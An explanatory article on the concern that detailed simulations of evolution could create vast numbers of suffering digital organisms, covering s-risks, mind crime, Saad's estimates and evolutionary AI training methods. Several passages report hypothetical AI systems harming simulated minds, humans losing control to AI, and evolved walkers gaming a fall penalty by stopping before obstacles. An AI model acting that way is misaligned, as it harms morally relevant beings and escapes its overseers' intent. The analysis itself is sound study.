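# Suffering in Simulated Evolution and Artificial Ecosystems

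## What is the concern about suffering in simulated evolution?

Simulated evolution is a computer process in which a population changes through inherited variation and differential reproduction. Biologists use it to study how life adapts, and engineers use it to find designs that nobody knows how to write by hand. The programs or simulated bodies that reproduce in it are called digital organisms. The concern is that a future simulation, far richer than any today, could contain animals that feel, and that ordinary evolutionary processes would then make enormous numbers of them suffer.

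A researcher who wants to know how often intelligence arises on planets like Earth might build a simulated planet with seas, weather and simple creatures that copy themselves with small errors, then run it for two million generations. Suppose one species resembles a frog. A million adults breed in each generation, every pair has a thousand young, and the population stays constant. Of the 500 million young that hatch each generation, about a million live to breed, and the other 499 million starve, fall ill or are eaten. Over the whole run, that makes about a thousand trillion early deaths in one species. The researcher did not want any of these deaths. She has done no harm if the frogs feel nothing, but if they feel hunger and fear, she has caused an immense amount of both.

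### The evolutionary loop

Simulations of this kind repeat four steps: variation, scoring, selection and copying. In a population of ten, for example, each organism has a genome, a short list of numbers that sets how fast it moves, how far it sees and when it turns towards food. These numbers differ slightly between organisms. Each organism spends 1,000 time steps in a small world, and a rule called the fitness function scores it by counting the food it eats. The program keeps the five organisms with the highest scores and deletes the rest. It then makes two copies of each remaining organism, changing a few numbers at random, and deletes the parents. The ten offspring go through the same steps.

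The average score in the first round was 5.6. The five that reproduced averaged 8.6, and if their offspring do as well as they did, the next generation will average 8.6 too. Most random changes do nothing or make an organism worse. The rare helpful change spreads because its carriers leave more copies. After many thousands of rounds, the population can have abilities that no programmer put in.

Selection ranks organisms by how much they eat, so the lower half of each generation leaves no descendants even when all of them are excellent foragers. An organism's feelings, if it has any, affect the outcome only when they change how much it eats.

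On the researcher's planet, nobody writes a fitness function. Animals that find food and escape predators leave young, and those that fail at either do not, so selection happens through hunger, disease and predation. This matters a good deal morally because deleting a program takes an instant, whereas an animal takes days to starve and experiences the whole process. The concern is strongest for simulated worlds where selection depends on which animals live and die instead of on a written fitness function.

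### What the terms mean

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Valence is how good or bad an experience feels, positive for a warm bath and negative for a burn. Suffering is experience with negative valence, and writers who worry about simulated evolution are mostly concerned with intense suffering. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, as a dog does.

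A digital organism can easily be programmed to lose energy as it moves, and to abandon whatever it is doing and head for food when its energy falls below 20. It behaves like a hungry animal, but the behaviour alone does not show whether it feels hungry. Beings without valence might also have moral status. In an undated encyclopedia entry on "mindcrime" (a term explained below), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his co-writers consider programs that are conscious but cannot feel pleasure or pain. Such programs would not suffer, but they might die in large numbers as the system replaced them. Yudkowsky and his co-writers think this might be a less severe catastrophe, but one that many people would still want to avoid.

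Tobias Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) defines s-risks, or suffering risks, as events that would bring about suffering vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks, instead requires the suffering to be significant compared with the future suffering that people's actions could affect. A future that is very good overall can still contain an s-risk. In the Center's example, an event that created 10^25 unhappy beings in a future with 10^35 happy ones would count as an s-risk, though only about one being in ten billion would be unhappy.

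Under Baumann's definition, which is used here, an s-risk must involve vastly more suffering than Earth's history has contained. If the simulated organisms were sentient, a single faithful rerun of life on Earth would contain roughly as much suffering as that history. This would be a moral disaster on a planetary scale, but not an s-risk. An s-risk would require many runs, or much larger ones.

### Where the concern came from

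Greg Egan's 1994 science-fiction novel *Permutation City* depicts intelligent life evolving inside a simulated universe. In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions that he posted in 2007 and revised in 2009, Egan wrote that what he most regretted about the book was treating this idea uncritically. Evolving intelligence from micro-organisms in this way, he argued, would require billions of sentient creatures to live, struggle and die, and anyone who did it would be morally bankrupt. He added that nobody has the right to inflict this again just because our own ancestors went through it, and that an AI created this way "would have every right to despise its creators". He objected to breeding, assessing and killing millions of sentient programs, but using evolutionary methods to find specialised programs for simple tasks seemed harmless to him.

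Egan also wrote "Crystal Nights", a story about a billionaire who does this. He keeps adjusting his simulated universe to push its inhabitants towards abstract thought, language and mathematics, and whole species appear and die out in moments. Vector's *BSFA nominee* (2009) reads the story as an answer to the old theological question of what sort of being would design a world with this much misery to get an evolutionary result.

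Brian Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) describes what a civilization with astronomical computing power might do routinely, rather than in a single reckless project like Egan's. A superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that wanted to know what kinds of extraterrestrials exist might run vast numbers of simulations of evolution on different kinds of planet. Scientists might run still more, of organisms that never existed but could have. Most of the simulated animals would die painfully soon after birth, as most wild animals do. Tomasik also imagined decillions (1 decillion is 10^33) of learning agents self-aware enough to feel pain and pleasure. He began the essay in December 2011 and last updated it in July 2019, so this passage may be later than the first draft.

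In the essay, Tomasik estimated about a 70 percent chance that space colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents. This estimate covers every way he could think of that colonization might affect suffering, including by spreading real wildlife to other planets, and does not count happiness. He gave no separate estimate for simulated evolution.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the broader kind of wrong "mind crime" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, explains mind crime as an AI containing morally relevant computations and treating them badly. Its example is an AI that simulates people to learn human psychology and then destroys them. Bostrom had listed mind crime among the "malignant" failures of AI, which involve human extinction and allow no second try. One participant in the group objected that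 it does not belong there, since it need not stop actual humans from going about their lives and could easily happen twice. The objection seems right, and it also raises the troubling possibility that people outside the machine might never notice the harm.

The idea of mind crime extended the concern to simulations that nobody set up as experiments. Egan's billionaire knows that he is running a world, but Yudkowsky and his co-writers describe an AI that merely thinks about how intelligent life might arise elsewhere, perhaps to judge whether any exists nearby, in so much detail that the thinking itself contains living beings. A simulation of evolution could therefore be one step in a machine's reasoning about something else. The problem is harder to avoid with evolutionary methods than with most others, because they work by producing many candidates and discarding most of them, even if the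 candidates are minds. In their entry, Yudkowsky and his co-writers complained that literally nobody outside two institutes ever discussed mindcrime, which overlooks Egan at least.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives the fullest statement of the concern. It sorts s-risks by cause. Agential s-risks come from someone who intends harm. Natural ones happen without any agent's involvement, as when animals suffer on a distant planet that nobody has visited. Incidental ones are side effects of some other goal, and the guide includes detailed simulations of evolution in this category, along with the forced labour of digital minds. In its example, a civilization simulates the evolution of different kinds of life to predict how other civilizations behave and avoid harmful encounters with them. Many generations would suffer inside those simulations. The operators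 might leave the suffering in because removing it would make the results less accurate, or because removing it takes time and effort. The guide compares this with animal testing and with past experiments on people who had not consented.

The literature is small, and several of its sources are connected. The Center hosts Tomasik's essay and credits him with essentially coining the idea of s-risks, and Baumann draws on the Center's definition. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the concern is sound. Egan seems to have arrived at it separately, by reconsidering his own plot. All of them are arguing about technology that does not exist, so their arguments have to be judged by their reasoning.

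### The argument in five premises

None of these writers sets the steps out one by one. Reconstructed from what they say, the argument needs five premises:

1. Someone with the necessary resources will want to simulate the evolution of life or minds in detail.
2. Such simulations will be affordable.
3. The organisms in them will be sentient.
4. The lives of those organisms will contain much suffering.
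5. No gentler method will replace these simulations.

If all five premises are true, simulated evolution causes large amounts of suffering, and with enough runs the result is an s-risk. Any one of them could be false while the other four are true, and the argument would then fail.

The premise about motive fails if the people or machines with the computing power have no scientific, practical or even idle interest in evolved worlds. Whether the simulations would be worth the computing resources is a separate question. Tomasik argues that computing power could be plentiful because life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilization that harvested more of it could run orders of magnitude more computation than biology does now. Even so, rerunning evolution might take too much computation, or be feasible only in a version so crude that its animals are little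 more than dots on a grid.

The premise that simulated beings are sentient could be false for two reasons. Perhaps no computation feels anything, however detailed it is. Or perhaps some computations would, but simulations of evolution leave out the parts of an animal that feeling depends on, because researchers don't need them. According to the guide, a simulation that represents a world accurately enough to be worth running may, for that same reason, contain beings who feel. More detail makes sentience more likely but also takes more computing power. The argument therefore holds only if some level of detail is enough for feeling and still practical to run.

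The premise about suffering concerns how much of it there is, not whether it outweighs happiness in these lives, which is harder to establish for wild animals and their simulated counterparts. How much the balance matters depends on one's ethics. Baumann describes a scheme by David Althaus that distinguishes two ratios. The first, an ethical ratio, is how much happiness a person thinks would make up for a given amount of suffering. The second is how much happiness the person expects the future to contain relative to suffering. Two people could agree on every fact about a simulated frog's life and still disagree about whether the simulation was a tragedy, because their ethical ratios differ.

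The last premise concerns alternatives, and it fails if a gentler method works and people actually use it. A researcher might get her answer without creating any animals. Yudkowsky and his co-writers point out that an efficient model of a person may represent many possibilities at once, as probabilities, without computing any particular individual, and the same might be true of an efficient model of evolution. They warn that this offers no guarantee, since what remains in the model could still be enough for a mind. A designer might also keep the simulation and change the lives inside it.

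This argument needs all five premises to be true, so its probability falls quickly if each is uncertain. For illustration, if each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would hold about 33 percent of the time. At 50 percent each, they would all hold about 3 percent of the time. The Center's general case for taking s-risks seriously is different because it holds that astronomical suffering could come about in many unrelated ways, any one of which would be enough. Simulated evolution is one of those ways, and refuting it would not rule out the others. Nor would a low probability be enough to dismiss the concern, because a single run might contain a very large number of lives.

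## Why would anyone simulate the evolution of life and minds?

A simulation of evolution can leave out individual animals. Ecologists can describe a population of hares with the equation dH/dt = aH − bHF, where H and F are the numbers of hares and foxes, a is the rate at which hares breed and b is the rate at which each fox catches them. The term bHF is the number of hares that foxes eat per unit of time. A computer can run this equation through a million simulated years without representing any particular hare, so nothing in the simulation could feel fear. An individual-based model instead gives each hare its own position, energy store and, in detailed versions, brain.

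How worrying a motive is therefore depends on the model it requires. Some questions can be answered with equations or by simulating a short stretch of history, while others require simulating individual animals over hundreds of millions of years.

### The history of life

A simulation of the origin of life would show how non-living chemicals first formed something that copies itself, and how often this happens on young planets. It would have to model molecules in detail, but it could stop at the first cells, about three billion years before the first animals. A researcher studying only the origin of life would have no reason to create anything with a nervous system.

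Simulations must run far longer to show how often intelligence arises. Much of the interest in this question comes from the Fermi paradox. As Caspar Oesterheld explains in *Civilizational filters and distribution of values in the multiverse*, the galaxy probably has many habitable planets, some older than Earth. If evolution had gone the same way there as here, some of those planets should have produced civilizations whose signals we could detect, yet we have detected none. Something must usually stop lifeless matter from turning into a visible civilization, and this obstacle is called the Great Filter. It may lie in our past, if hardly any planet gets beyond single cells, or in our future, if civilizations nearly always destroy themselves.

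The philosopher Bradford Saad, in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), suggests that simulations could help to find out whether the filter is early or late. Evidence for an early filter would be good news, because humanity would already have passed it. An early filter would also make human choices more important, since no other civilization would be likely to create anything of value in the part of the universe we can reach.

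Earth's history is a poor guide to how often intelligence evolves because of a selection effect, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains in a summary of work by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Intelligence might evolve on one Earth-like planet in ten or on one in 10^1000. Either way, everyone who asks lives on a planet where it did evolve, and so sees the same evidence. Simulated planets would avoid this problem because researchers could also count the ones where intelligence didn't evolve.

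She might need a great many runs, though. If intelligence arose on one planet in ten, the chance of fifty runs in a row without it would be 0.9^50, or about half a percent. But after a thousand runs without it, she could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To measure a rate of one in a million, she would need millions of runs. Runs that never produce intelligence can still produce animals such as fish, which would exist for as long as the run lasts. Unless she stops such runs early, she would have to create more animals to measure a lower rate.

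Some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve is available without a simulation. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved abilities related to intelligence separately from humans. Shulman and Bostrom treat them as unbiased evidence, because we would be here to ask the question even if octopuses were unintelligent. But these animals share an ancestor with us that already had nerve cells, so they provide little evidence about how hard the earlier steps were.

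Another way to save effort is to skip the animals and begin with a civilization. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) call a run a "Fermi simulation" if it helps its operator estimate how common different kinds of civilization are. They argue that any extraterrestrial intelligence would have a reason to run many of these, since it would face the Fermi paradox too. In one version, the computer simulates in detail only the people who could affect whether their civilization survives, perhaps a thousand, and fills in everyone else roughly. This could reveal a filter in our future, but not one in the distant past, because the simulation leaves that period out.

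In his book *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked a related question, whether replaying the tape of life would produce anything like the same animals, and he thought it would not. Testing this on a computer would take repeated runs from the same starting point, which could be as late as the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago. The model would need to include individual animals because the accidents that interested Gould happen to individuals, as when a flood drowns the only carrier of a useful mutation. Experiments with simple digital organisms can test whether evolution repeats itself in a simple world, but not whether Earth would produce backbones or brains a second time.

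How repeatable evolution is would affect how many runs the other projects need. If evolution tends towards the same results, a few runs are enough to find them. If small accidents greatly change the results, each run reveals little about the others, and researchers need a vast number of runs to estimate reliably how often each result occurs.

### Consciousness and moral belief

No theory of which beings are conscious is generally accepted, and Saad thinks more data may be needed. He proposes testing digital systems. Researchers can copy these systems exactly and run them at high speed, and the systems' inner workings may be easier to record and alter than those of animals. Placing the systems in virtual environments would make the tests even faster. This is a reason to build simulated worlds, but not to rerun evolution, because the test subjects need not have evolved.

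Another reason to rerun evolution would be to learn when experience first appeared and what it was for. The simulation would have to begin with the simplest nervous systems and model individual brains closely. Even then, researchers would see only structure and behaviour, so they would need a separate test for which animals feel anything. A positive result would mean they had already created a feeling animal, along with its relatives and rivals. This project could succeed only by creating sentience, which might be an unwanted side effect in a study of how often intelligence arises.

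The project on moral belief starts from evolutionary debunking arguments. Suppose that a slightly different evolutionary history would have left humans with no sense that parents owe their children anything. According to moral realism, there are objective moral facts, and these would have been the same in either history. Our beliefs about parents would then be right only by luck, if at all, and so would hardly count as knowledge. The argument depends on the empirical assumption that histories close to ours would have produced different moral beliefs. Its opponents can reply that evolution reliably favours reason in species like ours, and that reason leads to the same moral conclusions.

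Saad suggests settling this by simulating evolution under a range of conditions that produce human-like creatures, then comparing the creatures' moral beliefs. The argument would be strengthened if those beliefs varied widely and weakened if they rarely varied. If beliefs about duties varied but beliefs about the importance of good consequences stayed the same, the results would cast doubt only on the beliefs about duties. Saad thinks this could help people decide which moral beliefs an AI system should act on.

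The test would not settle every debunking argument. Some depend on whether we would have held the same beliefs even if the moral facts had been different, and it is hard to see how a simulation could vary those facts.

Because the histories of interest are close to our own, the simulations could begin with apes a few million years ago. But their inhabitants would have to be complex enough to hold moral beliefs, and the computer would have to model each one as a member of a society. Saad expects anyone collecting data on frequencies to run many of these simulations. He includes this work among his examples of catastrophic research, by which he means research that simulates vast numbers of suffering minds.

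### Ecosystems and alien values

People who wanted to bring life to another planet would have a practical reason to simulate it first: to find out whether a proposed mixture of plants and animals could survive there, and for how long. They would need to simulate decades or centuries of ecology but little evolution, and equations like the one for hares would often be enough. They would need to simulate individual animals when behaviour affected the outcome, for instance if a species had to find its way between scattered lakes. Such a simulation could even prevent suffering, by predicting a mass starvation before anyone shipped the animals.

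Tomasik doubts that the need will arise. He relies on estimates that making a planet habitable takes at least thousands of years, while developing human-level digital intelligence should take a few hundred at most. Digital minds also do not need breathable air.

Learning what alien civilizations are likely to value is a stronger motive, because a great deal could depend on it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, a civilization simulates others to avoid harmful encounters. *Our Reality*, a forum post about an AI that cares only about making paperclips, extends this reasoning to rival AIs. There are far fewer kinds of mind that could evolve than kinds of AI that could be built, so the AI could begin by simulating evolved species and use the results to estimate which AIs it is likely to meet. This would help it decide how much to spend on weapons. If each side could work out what the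 other values, they might also begin to trade before they met. An AI could have these reasons to simulate evolution without being curious about nature or interested in animals.

A more unusual version involves civilizations that can never meet. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Oesterheld considers agents who reason in similar ways but live too far apart to communicate. If one agent decides to take the others' values into account, the others are more likely to decide the same because they reason alike. He argues that everyone should promote a single weighted sum of all the participants' values to get the full benefit. To do this, an agent has to find out what the others value, and simulating evolution might be one way. Turchin and colleagues include trade of this kind among the reasons for an AI to simulate the origins of other AIs. The AI might also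 run such simulations to estimate what proportion of other AIs would cause astronomical suffering, though the simulations could themselves add to suffering.

Research on alien values could require very long simulations of many kinds of planet. A species descended from solitary hunters that left thousands of eggs to hatch alone may want different things from one descended from herd animals that raised a single calf. But only the ancestors of the eventual civilization need to be simulated in much detail. Bostrom, in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), discusses selective simulations of human history, in which most of the population are "shadow-people", simulated just well enough that the fully simulated people notice nothing odd. He was not sure how much computation this would save, or whether anything could behave exactly like a person without having experiences. A frog that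 serves only as prey should be easier to simplify in this way than a person, since it doesn't have to hold a conversation.

Nobody knows in advance which animals will have intelligent descendants. A simulator could deal with this by running a crude version first and then repeating the promising branches in detail.

These motives all treat a simulation as a source of answers. Engineers who evolve agents in order to build AI want the agents themselves.

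### How likely are the simulations?

Saad's estimates concern "large-scale social simulations", which model at least tens of thousands of minds, some of the thinking inside each one, and the interactions between them. The modelled minds need not be conscious. Saad notes that enlarging an existing strategy game and giving its characters some rudimentary thinking would be enough to create such a simulation. He thinks it more than 90 percent likely that people will run at least thousands of them within a century, for research, entertainment or economic purposes, provided that no catastrophe or strict regulation halts technological progress.

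For large-scale simulations with conscious minds, he gives only about a 60 percent chance that they will become feasible, again assuming that nothing halts technological progress over the century. If they do, he sees three possibilities:

| What happens if simulations with conscious minds become feasible | Saad's probability |
|---|---|
| People run them on a large scale without believing that they contain conscious minds | about 40% |
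| People run them on a large scale intentionally | about 60% |
| Nobody runs them on a large scale | about 25% |

A large scale here means at least thousands of simulations. The figures add up to 125 percent because the first two possibilities overlap. People might run some conscious simulations knowingly and others unknowingly, or the people running a single simulation might disagree about whether it contains conscious minds. The chance that nobody runs them widely is 25 percent, so the chance that somebody does is 75 percent, and the overlap is 40 + 60 − 75, or 25 percent. Multiplying the 75 percent by the 60 percent for feasibility gives a 45 percent chance that people run conscious simulations on a large scale, if technological progress continues.

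Of the 25 percent, Saad assigns only about 5 percent to a ban that humans enforce everywhere, and about 15 percent to humans losing control to AI systems that choose not to run such simulations.

Only part of the 45 percent involves evolution, and Saad doesn't estimate how much. Simulated offices full of digital workers would also count, as would games with conscious characters. As a rule of thumb, he considers simulations less likely the more computation and advanced technology they require, which would put long, detailed simulations of evolution among the less likely.

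In a later survey, *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimate was a 65 percent chance that someone creates one by 2100, which is similar to the earlier figure but for a different event. The experts disagreed about whether this would happen deliberately or as a by-product of something else, which fits Saad's earlier division between intentional and unwitting simulations. But Caviola and Saad told them to ignore minds with much less capacity for welfare than a typical human, which probably excludes most simulated animals. They also warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already considered digital minds plausible or important.

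### Would better methods arrive first?

The most serious objection to all the scientific and strategic motives is that a civilization able to rerun evolution would have easier ways to learn the same things. It would presumably have AI far more capable than any human scientist. Such an AI might use good theories, genomes, telescopes and a few small models to work out how often intelligence arises, without simulating any animals. Bostrom made an early version of this point about ancestor-simulations, which are detailed simulations of a civilization's own past. He thought it not too implausible that they would have negligible scientific value to beings so much more intelligent than us.

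Saad accepts that other technology may make research simulations obsolete before anyone can run them, but he offers six reasons not to count on it. Four of them describe ways in which superintelligence might be late, absent or of limited use:

- The first AI with human-level abilities might be a copy of a human brain or a piece of laboratory-grown brain tissue, with superintelligence still decades away.
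- Safety concerns might prevent anyone from building superintelligence.
- Superintelligence might work only in narrow fields where exact long-term prediction is possible.
- It might be so expensive or hard to get access to that researchers would find simulations cheaper.

These are good reasons to expect simulations of economies and epidemics, which could be feasible fairly soon, but weaker reasons to expect simulations of evolution. A society with little or no superintelligence probably won't have the computing power to rerun hundreds of millions of years of animal life. Saad himself wrote in 2023 that the route through copied brains had come to look less plausible, and most experts in the 2025 survey expected the first digital minds to be machine-learning systems.

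Saad's fifth reason is that developers may want to test a superintelligent AI in a simulated world before releasing it into the real one. They would need to simulate a modern society convincingly, but they wouldn't need to simulate the early evolution of life.

His remaining reason is that even a superintelligence has limited computing power. It could not predict the future of a society or a climate exactly from fundamental physics, so it would have to approximate, and simulations are often a good way to do that. Evolution presents the same difficulty. If a drought or a chance mutation can change everything that follows, there may be no formula that gives the outcome without working through the steps.

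But limited computing power is also a reason to keep simulations crude. A superintelligence that had to save computing power would replace the hares with an equation wherever this didn't change the answer. Saad's reason therefore makes simulations of evolution likely, but simulations with animals detailed enough to feel are less likely.

Simulators have the least reason to simplify when they are studying the minds themselves. A model without minds cannot show how consciousness arose or what evolved creatures come to value. Even here, a rough answer may be enough. Oesterheld argues that his form of cooperation does not require perfect knowledge of others' values, and that the study of how morality evolved on Earth already allows educated guesses. Whether anyone would go further depends on how much they value the extra precision. A biologist might not value it much, but an AI deciding how to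 divide a galaxy's resources between weapons and trade might use a great deal of computation to get a slightly better estimate.

Better scientific methods would also not stop people who want simulated nature for its own sake. Tomasik imagines future people running it because they find it beautiful, much as people now visit the Serengeti. Bostrom speculates that advanced beings might lose interest in such pastimes and get their pleasure more efficiently by stimulating the brain directly. This would protect simulated beings only if almost everyone able to run the simulations lost interest or was reliably stopped by law. Moral objections would also be insufficient if only some operators held them. Turchin and colleagues point out that if benevolent civilizations refuse to run simulations that contain suffering, a larger share of the remaining simulations will belong to operators who don't care.

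## Is AI already being built by evolving agents in large numbers?

Today's strongest AI systems come mainly from gradient training on data that humans made, such as text. Researchers have evolved agents by the million, but these agents were tiny neural networks. Whether engineers evolve agents depends mostly on cost, and evolution is not yet the cheapest way to make capable AI. If it were, companies would run it all the time and discard a great many agents for every useful one.

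The idea of evolving machine intelligence is as old as the digital computer. As Taylor, Dorin and Korb recount in *Digital Genesis* (2015), Alan Turing proposed in 1950 to mutate a learning program and let a human experimenter judge the results. He tried something like this himself, apparently with little success. Between 1953 and 1956, Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first substantial experiments at Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study, in which patterns in a row of cells copied themselves, exchanged material and became parasites on one another. He hoped for unlimited evolution towards complex digital life. For the next thirty years, most researchers in the field had the more practical aim of finding good solutions to problems they had already set.

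### Neuroevolution

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Neuroevolution means evolving these weights, the structure of the network, or both. In 2002, Stanley and Miikkulainen introduced a well-known early method, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*.

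NEAT usually starts with 150 networks whose inputs connect directly to their outputs. In each generation, the program scores every network and groups those with similar genomes into species. It deletes the lowest scorers and breeds the rest, mostly by crossing two parents. Mutations change the weights and occasionally add a connection or a unit. The offspring then replace the whole population, except for the best network in each species with more than five members, which survives unchanged.

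The species are meant to protect new structures. An extra unit usually makes a network worse at first because its weights take several generations to adjust. If every network competed with every other, the program would delete most new structures before they became useful.

Stanley and Miikkulainen first tested NEAT on XOR, a small logic problem whose correct output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The program gave each network the four possible pairs of inputs, added up its errors, subtracted the total from 4 and squared the result to get its fitness. A network that always answered 0.5 would have a total error of 2 and a fitness of 4, while a perfect network would have a fitness of 16. Over 100 runs, NEAT took an average of 32 generations and 4,755 networks to find a solution.

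Each run went through thousands of networks, but each network only answered four tiny problems. The harder tests were more like a life, because what a network did at one moment affected what it faced at the next. It had to push a cart back and forth to keep two poles balanced on it. Stanley and Miikkulainen used a population of 1,000 for the hardest version.

### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy, in the form now common in AI, keeps only one parent network. The program makes many copies of it, adds small random numbers to each copy's weights, and runs each copy through one episode, such as a single game. It then moves the parent's weights in the direction that tended to raise the score. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used this rule:

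new θ = θ + α × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ) / (nσ)

Here θ is the parent's weights and n is the number of candidates. Each ε is the random change for one candidate, σ sets how large these changes are, and F is the candidate's score. The learning rate, α, sets how much the parent's weights change.

Suppose a forager has a single weight, which is now 1.0, and let σ be 0.5. The program tries four candidates and counts the food each one eats:

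| Random number ε | Weight tried (1.0 + 0.5ε) | Food eaten F | F × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 8 | 8 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 4 | −4 |
| +2 | 2.0 | 9 | 18 |
| −2 | 0.0 | 1 | −2 |

The last column adds up to 20. Dividing by nσ, which is 4 × 0.5, gives 10. With a learning rate of 0.05, the parent's weight rises by 0.5, from 1.0 to 1.5. At the end of the generation, the program discards all four candidates, including the one that ate the most, and keeps only the parent. The poor foragers helped improve the parent by showing which direction to avoid.

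Because the candidates run independently, the method suits many processors. Salimans and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with about 11 hours on a single 18-core machine. They also trained networks on 51 Atari video games, using a billion frames for each game, which is more than six months of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

They compared the evolution strategy with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Reinforcement learning usually relies on gradient training, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect performance and then adjusts all the weights together. The evolution strategy beat an established gradient-based method on 23 of the Atari games and did worse on 28. To match that method's final performance on most games, it needed between 3 and 10 times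 as much experience, though each unit of experience took less computation. If the players could feel anything, the extra experience would matter morally even if the total computation were the same.

### Population-based training

Population-based training combines gradient learning with selection. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) used it to find good hyperparameters, the settings that control how a network learns, such as the learning rate. A bad choice can ruin a long training run, and the best value may change during the run.

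"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" trained between 10 and 80 reinforcement learning agents in parallel. Each agent learned by gradient descent for between 1 and 10 million steps before the program compared it with the others. In one version, if an agent ranked in the bottom 20 percent, the program replaced its weights and settings with those of a random agent from the top 20 percent. The program multiplied each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continued. In a population of 40, eight agents would be at risk of replacement at any moment.

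Agents reach the comparison at different times, so there are no generations in the usual sense. When an agent loses, a slightly altered copy of a better agent takes its place in the population and continues learning.

The method, run with 40 agents, raised average performance on a set of three-dimensional navigation and puzzle tasks from 93 to 106 percent of the human level. Jaderberg and colleagues found that 20 to 40 agents were enough for strong and consistent gains, and that larger populations added progressively less. Engineers using the method therefore have little reason to create agents in vast numbers.

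The members of the population don't have to be agents in a world. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained 32 translation models this way, and *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a model that generates human speech.

### Tasks that change with the agents

In the methods so far, a human chooses the task, whereas open-ended learning keeps generating new ones. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) did this with a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional simulation. POET starts with level ground and a walker controlled by a random network. Once the walker does well, the program alters the ground to make new courses with gaps, stumps, stairs or rough surfaces. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the existing walkers, and it gives priority to courses unlike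 those it already has.

Each course has its own walker, which an evolution strategy improves. In every generation, the program makes 512 altered copies of the walker and runs each one for up to 2,000 time steps. If a copy falls, its run ends early and it loses 100 points. The program combines the scores into one update and discards the copies. At intervals, it also tests walkers on other courses and replaces a course's walker if one from elsewhere does better. When there are more than 20 courses, the program drops the oldest.

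A single run lasted up to 25,200 generations and took about 10 days on 256 processor cores. Twenty courses with 512 copies each would produce about 258 million candidates over 25,200 generations. The real number was probably lower because a run starts with one course, though the estimate also leaves out the extra trials for new courses and transfers. Each candidate was very simple, with two hidden layers of 40 units.

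The transfers between courses were essential. With transfers switched off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category. In one run with transfers, a walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling along on its knees. Its offspring on a course with stumps had to learn to stand up and jump. After the program moved it back to flat ground, the offspring developed a faster and more efficient walk than the original walker's. Wang and colleagues also ran the evolution strategy directly on some of POET's hard courses, and its walkers learned to stop in front of obstacles to avoid the penalty for falling.

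These results suggest that solving hard problems may require keeping many lineages alive, including some that seem to lead nowhere, which would favour large, varied populations. However, the evidence comes from one simple walking task, and the follow-up paper *Enhanced POET* (2020) says the original POET still had difficulty with the old problem of balancing creativity and optimization.

DeepMind's XLand system, described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021), used richer worlds. It placed agents in three-dimensional landscapes with simulated physics and up to three players. An agent saw the scene from its own position and received a goal, such as holding a purple sphere or staying out of an opponent's sight. Each episode lasted 900 steps, equivalent to two minutes.

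Training had three levels. Over seconds, each agent's network learned by gradient-based reinforcement learning. Over hours, population-based training compared the agents and changed which tasks they practised on. In the later stages, the program overwrote an agent only if another did better across low, middling and typical scores, so an agent with a distinct strength could survive. Over days, a whole population completed its training, and the members of a new population then learned partly by imitating its best agent. Stooke and colleagues called each population a generation and trained five.

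An XLand generation therefore differs greatly from a POET generation, which ends after one brief trial per candidate. In one set of XLand tests, each agent trained for 20 billion steps, or about 22 million episodes and 85 years of play. At the reported training speed, this would take less than five days. If experience matters morally, counting generations or discarded agents could be badly misleading.

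Selection between agents contributed less to performance than the selection of training tasks. When Stooke and colleagues replaced population-based training with eight agents on fixed settings, the best agent's performance fell by about 20 percent. Without the program that kept choosing suitable tasks, performance fell by about 65 percent. In every version, gradient learning made all the detailed changes to the networks.

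### Evolution and language models since 2025

Much of the newer work applies evolution to large language models, which first learn by predicting human text. Many researchers believed that evolution strategies could not work on networks this large. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported the first successful use of these strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of weights. Fine-tuning means adapting a trained model to particular tasks.

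The procedure is the same as for the forager. The program adds random noise to copies of one parent model, gives the copies a set of problems, scores their answers and combines the results into a new parent. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes this method as competitive with reinforcement learning in many areas, including mathematical reasoning. The paper compares models tuned by each method on how often they solve a mathematical problem at least once in several attempts.

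Evolution strategies can also help when ordinary gradient training does not fit the goal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to reward a model for how well its answer to a question matches its answer to a second question about its own knowledge. Standard gradient training processes the two questions as separate examples and cannot calculate a gradient across them, whereas an evolution strategy needs only a score for the pair.

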